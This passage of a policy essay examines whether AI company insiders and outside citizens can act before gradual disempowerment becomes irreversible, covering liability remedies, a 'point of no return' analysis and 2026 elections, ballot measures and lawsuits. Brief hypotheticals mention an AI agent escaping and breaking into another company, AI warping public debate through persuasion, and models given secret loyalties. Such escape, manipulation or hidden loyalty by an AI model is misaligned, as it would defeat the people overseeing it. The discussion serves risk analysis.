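Personal liability has no upside, unlike a large shareholding. A shareholder gains if a gamble succeeds and can't lose more than the shares are worth if it fails. A personally liable banker could also lose a house, and so had a reason to care about depositors even after the shares became worthless. The risk was also only a few years away, and creditors could easily find the banker.

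### A model of elites who suffer later

*Human and Nature Dynamics (HANDY)* (Motesharrei, Rivas and Kalnay, 2014) presents a model in which a protected elite feels a collapse later than commoners do. Four equations track the numbers of commoners and elites, a natural resource, and society's stored wealth. Commoners do all the work, and each member of the elite receives $\kappa$ times as much as a commoner.

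When stored wealth $w$ falls below a threshold $w^*$, everyone's share shrinks in proportion. Commoners start to go hungry at once, but elites do so only when

$$w < \frac{w^*}{\kappa}.$$

If wealth shrinks at a steady rate $k$ and elites receive $\kappa$ times as much as commoners, elites begin to go hungry $\ln(\kappa)/k$ years after commoners do. At 10% a year, the delay is 23 years if elites receive ten times as much and 46 years if they receive a hundred times as much. Motesharrei, Rivas and Kalnay suggest that such a buffer lets elites continue with "business as usual", and that this may help explain why Roman and Mayan elites allowed their societies to collapse.

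HANDY is a model, not evidence that this happened. The delay follows from equations its creators chose, and its elites never make decisions, so it can't test whether protected people become less cautious. Joseph Tainter, an anthropologist who studies the collapse of societies, objected that there was no evidence that elite consumption had brought down ancient societies. The model also holds inequality fixed during each run, although people might rebel or redistribute wealth as conditions worsened.

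Even if HANDY described ancient societies well, its predictions might be too optimistic for AI. In the model, elites eventually starve because they depend on commoners' work. If AI did that work, the owners of AI companies could lose most of the population's labour and keep their income, so $t_L$, the date when leaders are harmed, might never arrive.

### Bringing the cost forward

Governments or companies could try to make insiders bear losses sooner, which would reduce the delay $T$ in the earlier deterrence formula. They could also try to make those losses harder to escape, which would reduce $e$, the share of the loss that exit avoids. These remedies differ in what they make insiders care about.

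| Remedy | What determines the insider's cost |
|---|---|
| Longer lock-ups | The company's share price |
| Deferred pay | The share price for deferred shares, or the company's survival for deferred cash |
| Pay reclaimed after harm | The event that triggers repayment, which could be harm to others |
| Personal liability | Harm to others that a court blames on the insider |
| Compulsory insurance | Expected harm to others, as an insurer estimates it |
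| Punitive damages | Harm to others, including harm that nearly happened |

Longer lock-ups would stop insiders from selling before bad news arrived. Lloyd Blankfein, then head of Goldman Sachs, proposed in 2009 that senior executives keep most of their shares at least until they retire. Under such a rule, an AI executive would have more to lose from a hidden defect or a scandal than under Anthropic's lock-up, which let some insiders sell on the first day.

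But tying insiders to the share price can strengthen their motive to race. Suppose the shares of the company that wins an AI race rise fivefold while its rivals' shares become worthless, and that going faster raises one company's chance of winning from 20% to 30%. For an employee of that company who can't sell, going faster raises the expected value of $10 million in shares from $10 million to $15 million, while an employee who has already sold gains nothing from it. In gradual disempowerment the incentive could be even worse, because other people's losses might push the shares up.

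Deferred cash avoids part of this problem. An executive who will receive $10 million in 2036 if the company is still solvent has a reason to avoid bankruptcy but gains little from a fivefold rise in its shares. Deferred cash might have helped at Lehman, but it wouldn't make an executive care about people outside the company, which could stay solvent while most of them lost their influence.

Reclaiming pay after harm, often called a clawback, could do more, depending on what triggers it. Bebchuk and colleagues wanted banks to recover bonuses when the results behind them didn't last, and US rules adopted in 2022 make listed companies recover some executive pay after correcting their accounts. Both triggers protect investors. An AI company could instead reclaim pay if outside evaluators found that executives had concealed a dangerous capability or given a model secret loyalties. A trigger for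 disempowerment would be much harder to write, since no single company would be responsible if wages fell or officials came to depend on AI.

Personal liability would make insiders pay for harm they caused. Their wealth wouldn't cover all the damage from a large catastrophe, but an Anthropic founder with nearly $20 billion in shares would have a great deal to lose. Founders might protect their money by moving it into family trusts, much as the marital property laws protected some bankers' households. Liability could also extend to investors. The law professors Hansmann and Kraakman note that people generally accept that limited liability encourages companies to take excessive risks, but usually tolerate this because it helps companies raise capital efficiently. If shareholders had to pay for damage that a company couldn't cover, they would have a reason to question a reckless founder, although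 Anthropic's share structure would still let the founders outvote them.

Compulsory insurance makes a company pay before anything goes wrong. A developer planning a risky release in January would pay a higher premium that month, even if the harm might not come for 20 years. Requiring companies to hold enough assets to cover possible harm would also help, though both requirements can exclude small firms that would have been safe. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, found that compulsory insurance tends to improve care when insurers can observe how careful a company is. Otherwise it can make the company less careful, because the insurer pays for its accidents. AI insurers would therefore need the kind of access that outside evaluators are only beginning to get.

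The legal scholar Gabriel Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), proposes combining insurance with punitive damages. Nobody can collect compensation after a sufficiently large catastrophe, so Weil argues that courts should make a developer pay extra when its AI causes a smaller harm that could have been far worse. Because victims of the smaller harm can still sue, the developer faces a penalty for the larger risk while courts can still impose one.

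Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe that does $100 trillion in damage, for an expected loss of $10 billion. It also has a 10% chance of causing a smaller accident that reveals the same danger. To make the developer pay for the full expected loss, a court would have to add $10 billion divided by 10%, or $100 billion, to the damages for the smaller accident. That is more than Anthropic raised in its public offering, which is why Weil also wants companies to carry insurance.

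American courts would probably resist awards of that size. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of more than nine times the victim's compensation would be constitutional. If the smaller accident did $5 million of damage, Weil's logic would require an award 20,000 times that amount. A legislature could make such awards easier to justify, but it couldn't simply overrule the constitutional limit.

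Weil's proposal suits misalignment much better than gradual disempowerment. If an AI agent escapes and breaks into another company, the break-in has an identifiable victim and is a warning of something worse. An accountant who loses work to a cheaper AI system generally has no legal claim, because courts don't treat ordinary competition as an injury. Insurance has the same problem, because insurers charge only for harm that someone might have to compensate. To cover lost livelihoods, a legislature would have to create a new duty to compensate people or tax AI companies directly.

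### Courts and creditors survived the earlier harms

After the 2008 crash, bank executives could still enjoy the money they had taken out of their firms because their property rights survived. Bankruptcy courts could divide what was left of Lehman, and asbestos victims could still seek compensation from Manville. Gradual disempowerment might leave no institution able to enforce property rights or settle claims against failed companies.

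This makes money earned early less useful to AI insiders than it was to bankers. It should worry a founder who expects courts and governments to decline, unless the founder also expects to control what replaces them.

It also makes punishment after the harm much less reliable. A contract might let a company reclaim pay in 2045, but by then the court might rely on that company's AI to investigate the case. In New England, a banker who ruined depositors couldn't expect the bank's failure to weaken the court that would hear their claims. An AI leader who ruined people's livelihoods might also have left them unable to enforce a judgment.

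Bankruptcies and cancers are also hard to miss once they happen, even if their causes took years to build up, whereas a gradual loss of influence may include no event that prompts a lawsuit. Bank regulators and insurers had many earlier failures to learn from, but nobody has data on how often societies recover from disempowerment.

Insurance premiums, deposits and taxes are therefore more promising than court penalties decades later. A government can collect the money while companies still need its permission, its electricity grid and its courts. But it would have to set the amounts before it could measure the harm, and the companies paying would have an incentive to argue that the harm will never come.

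## How long can people outside the companies still intervene?

Voters, courts, local residents and governments need to intervene while they still can, and they may lose the ability to do so years before AI systems or their owners openly take control.

### The point of no return

People planning careers in AI safety often ask when AI might take over. In *The date of AI Takeover* (2020), Kokotajlo argued that they should plan around an earlier date, the point of no return, after which nobody can prevent the takeover. If AI takes over in 2040 but nobody can prevent it after 2032, a researcher whose work produces results in 2035 will be too late. Kokotajlo quoted similar advice from the philosopher Toby Ord, who recommends focusing on "the time of action" rather than the time of the disaster.

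Kokotajlo gave three examples of how people could pass this point before AI had any political control. In the first, a developer has safely contained a superhuman system but can't align it, and rivals who don't believe the warnings are about to release their own. In the second, weaker AI systems have spread through the economy and earn so much money that politicians won't slow them down. People then wish they had built a political movement earlier, when there was less opposition. In the third, AI is good at little except persuasion, but it has made public debate so tribal that governments can't take the danger seriously.

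The example about the economy closely resembles gradual disempowerment. Kokotajlo adds that people might not lose their influence on a single day, and that they may have begun losing it years ago.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a related problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people could change it easily but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they do, they depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. In one of Collingridge's examples, a British royal commission in the early 1900s thought the car's worst effect was the dust it raised from untarred roads. By the time the larger harms became clear, people had built their towns around the car.

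Unlike with the car, researchers have described AI's possible harms in detail beforehand. But a forecast persuades fewer people than an injury does, so the dilemma remains in a weaker form. Collingridge's advice was to prefer decisions that are easy to reverse. Kokotajlo's team has since proposed something similar in the scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*. As Rodriguez and Cox summarise it on the Effective Altruism Forum, the United States and China agree to ban runaway AI self-improvement and verify that neither side cheats. Superintelligence arrives in 2040, after a cautious decade in which people spread its power widely and keep the process reversible.

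### A worked timeline

Suppose, for illustration, that people outside the companies suffer serious losses from year 2, insiders can exit from year 3, intervention stops being possible in year 6, and leaders suffer in year 10. Leaders who react only to harm they feel would start to resist in year 10, four years after intervention stopped being possible.

Leaders can do better if they look far enough ahead. A leader who takes seriously any harm less than five years away will become cautious in year 5, with a year to spare. One who looks only three years ahead will wait until year 7, which is too late. In general, leaders need to react more than $t_L - t_W$ years before the harm arrives.

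Outsiders suffer earlier but need time to respond. Suppose they take a year to understand what is happening to them, a year to elect a new government, and a year to pass and enforce a law. They would finish in year 5. If they had to wait an extra year for an election, they would finish in year 6, just as they lost the ability to intervene.

| Change to the dates | Leaders who react only to felt harm | Outsiders who need three years |
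|---|---|---|
| None | Four years too late | One year to spare |
| Leaders suffer in year 5 | One year to spare | One year to spare |
| Window closes in year 12 | Two years to spare | Seven years to spare |
| Window closes in year 4 | Six years too late | One year too late |
| Others suffer only from year 5 | Four years too late | Two years too late |
| Insiders can exit only from year 8 | Four years too late | One year to spare |

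The conclusion that leaders react too late is therefore wrong if something hurts them early, such as nationalisation or an uprising against AI companies. It is also wrong if people outside the companies can intervene for longer than expected, perhaps because robots arrive slowly or courts remain strong.

Changing the exit date affects leaders who anticipate harm, but not those who wait until they feel it. In year 5, a founder who expects to be harmed in year 10 could either slow the company down or sell shares and buy land abroad. If the founder couldn't sell until year 8, slowing down would be the more attractive choice.

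The most worrying row for outsiders is the one where they suffer only from year 5. They have three more comfortable years, but their warning comes too late to use. Earlier harm would be a useful warning if they were still strong enough to respond.

The table also assumes that outsiders keep their full influence until the day the window closes. If their influence instead falls steadily from year 2 to nothing in year 6, they have a quarter of it left in year 5, when their law takes effect. A company could then probably get the law weakened or ignored.

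### Do early harms help people respond?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson thinks that slow change gives people time to respond. In a coup or a takeover by misaligned AI, people may recognise the danger only when it is too late and a powerful opponent is working against them, so he argues that those risks need work now. He thinks work on gradual disempowerment can mostly wait, because people will understand the problem far better once it begins and could use powerful AI to help them respond. For example, everyone might have an AI system that represents their political interests and watches what officials do. If the process threatened everyone, they would also all have an enormous incentive to stop it.

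Kulveit and colleagues expect losses in one part of society to weaken people's defences in others. Voters might try to protect jobs through the state, but companies that profit from replacing workers can spend those profits on lobbying and changing public opinion. Friendlier laws then bring them more profit. Governments may meanwhile gain new ways to influence what citizens believe, which makes it harder for citizens to organise. Kulveit and colleagues note that even terrible governments have had to keep people fed or eventually collapse. People could wait out a bad system because it needed them, but a system that ran on AI might not collapse if it neglected them.

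A small calculation shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose a fraction $h$ of people have suffered losses and want change, and each of them keeps a fraction $k$ of their former influence. Everyone else keeps all of theirs and opposes change. The people who want change are stronger if $hk > 1 - h$, or

$$h > \frac{1}{1+k}.$$

If they have kept all their influence ($k = 1$), they need just over half the population. If they have kept a quarter of it, they need more than 80%.

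Suppose that in year 4, 60% of people have suffered and have kept 80% of their influence. With that much influence, they need to be about 56% of the population to win, so they win. If they wait until year 6, when 75% have suffered but have kept only a quarter of their influence, they lose. By then, as Davidson expects, the harm is more obvious and more people are angry about it, but the movement is weaker.

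Davidson's argument therefore depends on harm becoming visible faster than its victims lose influence. It is also strongest when everyone is under threat, but Davidson thinks a few people at the top would probably keep their power. In that case, the people with the most influence would have the least incentive to help. The AI representatives he describes could keep $k$ high, as long as the companies supplying them didn't shape their advice.

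The calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because people who haven't suffered don't always oppose those who have. They may have children looking for work, or think the outcome is unfair.

### What money bought in the November elections

The US midterm elections of November 3, 2026 were an early test of whether AI money could overpower voters. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that super PACs focused on AI had spent $72.3 million by November 6. (A super PAC is a political group that can spend unlimited sums if it doesn't coordinate with candidates.) Groups opposed to strict regulation spent $27.9 million of this, and groups that wanted stronger rules or campaigned against the industry's influence spent $44.4 million.

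The largest industry network, Leading the Future, picked three competitive general-election races and lost all of them. Two opposing groups, which campaign against AI money in politics, tried to defeat 10 candidates between them, and all 10 lost.

The industry's failure despite heavy spending may not contradict Kulveit and colleagues, because Democrats gained more than 40 House seats and most of the defeated targets were Republicans who might have lost anyway. Public First, a network that favours stricter safety rules, backed candidates from both parties. Gage reports that its Democrats won and its Republicans mostly lost, so party apparently mattered more than money.

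The industry also mostly stayed out of the close general-election contests. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an analysis by The Intercept, reports that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Leading the Future and Public First had together spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million supporting or opposing Alex Bores, who had written an AI regulation bill in New York. Bores lost in June. A primary has no contest between the parties to obscure the effect of money, so this defeat may be a better measure of the industry's strength than its November losses are. Both sides spent on the race, though, and Bores thought the spending had helped "elevate the issue of AI."

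A campaign group can influence politicians who fear it, even if it wins few races. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expects members of Congress to fear the industry's groups less after November. That would give people outside the companies more opportunity to intervene for a while, but Leading the Future, one of the industry's groups, still has more than $20 million and says it is preparing for 2028.

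Voters cared about AI, but it probably didn't decide most votes. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor. Knox (2026), in *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge*, reports that voters in NBC's polls were most concerned with economics. The two findings are compatible, since someone worried about electricity bills may blame a data centre. Hashim concludes that AI decided votes only in certain local races and ballot measures.

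### What residents can still withhold

The ballot measures are clearer evidence because people were voting directly on data centres. Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American politics, tracked 41 local measures, and voters chose to restrict or oppose data centres in 40 of them (Greenwood, 2026, *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*). Twenty-one of them were in Ohio (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). In a wider count of 45 measures by Redbud Consulting, the industry also won only one (Rogelberg, 2026, *Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer*).

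The successful measures included five complete bans and twelve partial ones. Others required a public vote on large projects, paused construction for six months or only expressed an opinion. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that more than half of all the measures began as citizens' initiatives, so residents didn't have to wait for politicians to act.

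Harwood, North Dakota, was the exception, and it illustrates Collingridge's dilemma on a small scale. The mayor signed a confidentiality agreement with the developer in July 2025. According to a resident, Michael Swartz, people in the town learned of the project about three weeks before construction began that September. Swartz and others drafted a measure requiring independent reviews and public hearings, but it covered only future projects. The data centre was already under construction when the town voted the measure down, 325 to 105. The mayor had argued that the measure would burden other businesses too, so the result isn't simply a vote for data centres.

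Residents have leverage over AI companies because the companies need land, electricity and permits. A worker replaced by AI can't usefully strike but can still vote to stop a data centre, so this leverage could outlast the leverage people have at work.

But a single town can't demand much. Suppose a site is worth $500 million to a developer, who could build in the next county for an extra $20 million. Then $c$ in the earlier formula is $20 million, and the town can demand at most that. If every suitable county imposes restrictions, $c$ rises to the extra cost of building abroad, which might be hundreds of millions. Restrictions in forty scattered towns probably don't raise $c$ much, but statewide limits could. The incoming governors of Georgia and Maine have both called for or supported a pause in construction (Ruddock 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*).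 Hashim quotes Goldman Sachs as warning that short-term moratoria could affect about 45% of the data centre capacity that companies plan to add in the United States.

Most of these voters were objecting to noise, water use and electricity bills, rather than trying to prevent gradual disempowerment. A company could meet many of those complaints by paying for its own power station. It would then get its data centre, and people elsewhere would still lose their work to the AI running there. But a moratorium slows the growth of computing power whatever its supporters' motives, and this could give people outside the companies more time to intervene.

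### A lawsuit to stop development

People outside the companies can also go to court, which doesn't require winning an election. On November 12, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal. The suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

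An order against all five companies would partly solve the problem that makes each reluctant to stop alone. It wouldn't bind Chinese developers, and the plaintiffs may struggle to obtain one. California's unfair competition law lets private plaintiffs sue only if they have lost money or property, and people who fear a future catastrophe generally haven't. Nonprofits may be able to meet this requirement, because the state's Supreme Court ruled in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023) that staff time an organisation had spent responding to a harmful practice could count as such a loss.

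A judge would also have to decide whether building a dangerous but legal product is "unfair", and appeals could last for years. Even a strong case might finish after people outside the companies had lost the ability to intervene. The suit could still help earlier if it forced companies to hand over internal documents about the risks. But executives who see their warnings quoted against them may stop giving warnings.

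### Congress and a reluctant president

Legislation could go much further than a town's ban, and Hashim thinks the elections made such legislation much more likely. He expects Congress to pass a bill early in 2027 that requires testing and approval of the most powerful models. The bill would be stronger than the FRONTIER Act, a proposal by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, argues that Democrats can't wait until 2028 to deliver those rules.

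On November 4, Hashim thought Democrats might end up with 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 in the House. With those numbers, they would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills need to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a presidential veto requires two-thirds of both chambers, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes, so Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives.

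President Trump may therefore decide the matter. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave America far behind China, according to Reuters. On November 19 he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. Before that speech, Hashim had suggested that electoral defeat and growing public concern might persuade Trump to sign a strong bill. The speech makes this less likely, although Trump's position has changed several times. His administration has also been willing to control AI companies without new laws, as when it used export controls against Anthropic.

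Democrats may not agree with each other either. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) note in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* that many different types of Democrat won, with little consensus about what to do. A bill that all of them could support might require safety tests but leave out a tax on AI profits. Such a bill would help against misaligned AI but do little for people whose work had lost its value.

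If Trump vetoes strong legislation and Congress can't override him, supporters may have to wait a little over two years, until a new president takes office in January 2029. If the window for intervention closes in six years, outsiders would still have nearly four years left after that. But if AI companies can automate their own research by the end of 2027, as Todd's extrapolation suggests, the window might close before the next president takes office. Nobody knows which timeline is closer to the truth, and that is a good reason not to rely on Davidson's advice to wait.

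### Can the people who suffer first restrain leaders?

People who suffer early can penalize leaders now, through a tax, a ban or a lost permit, even if leaders don't fear the distant future. This moves part of the leaders' harm from year 10 into the period when outsiders can still intervene. Irwin and colleagues report that technology shares fell sharply after the elections because investors feared a slower data centre buildout. Insiders whose wealth was in those shares lost money within days of the vote, much sooner than they would have suffered from any general loss of human influence.

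A setback of this kind encourages company leaders to please voters, though they can also respond by spending more on the next election. Whether it makes them more cautious depends on what voters ask for. If voters mostly want lower electricity bills, companies will offer those rather than more caution.

The people pressing for change in 2026 also hadn't lost much yet. There had been no economy-wide displacement, so most voters still had jobs, savings and organisations behind them. November therefore shows that citizens can respond while $k$ is close to 1. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that citizens could still do so after most of them had lost their leverage at work, which November didn't test.

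The opposition's funding may be less secure than its voter support. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's nonprofit arm, so some of the pressure for stricter rules depends on money from an AI company, which could end its support if it came to dislike the rules. Guardrails Alliance, one of the groups that targeted industry-backed candidates, is funded partly by teachers' unions, whose income comes from their members' wages. If AI replaced many teachers, the unions would lose income just when their members most needed them to campaign. Kulveit and colleagues describe losses reinforcing each other in this way, which gives such groups a reason to seek lasting protections while they can still pay for campaigns.

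Many of the people who could suffer first can't vote in American elections, whether on a local data centre or for Congress. A call-centre worker in Manila, for example, may lose their job to a model built in San Francisco. The Philippine government can tax or restrict the model's use at home, but the work might then move to a country that doesn't. To slow AI development, workers like this would depend largely on governments and voters in the countries where the leading companies operate.
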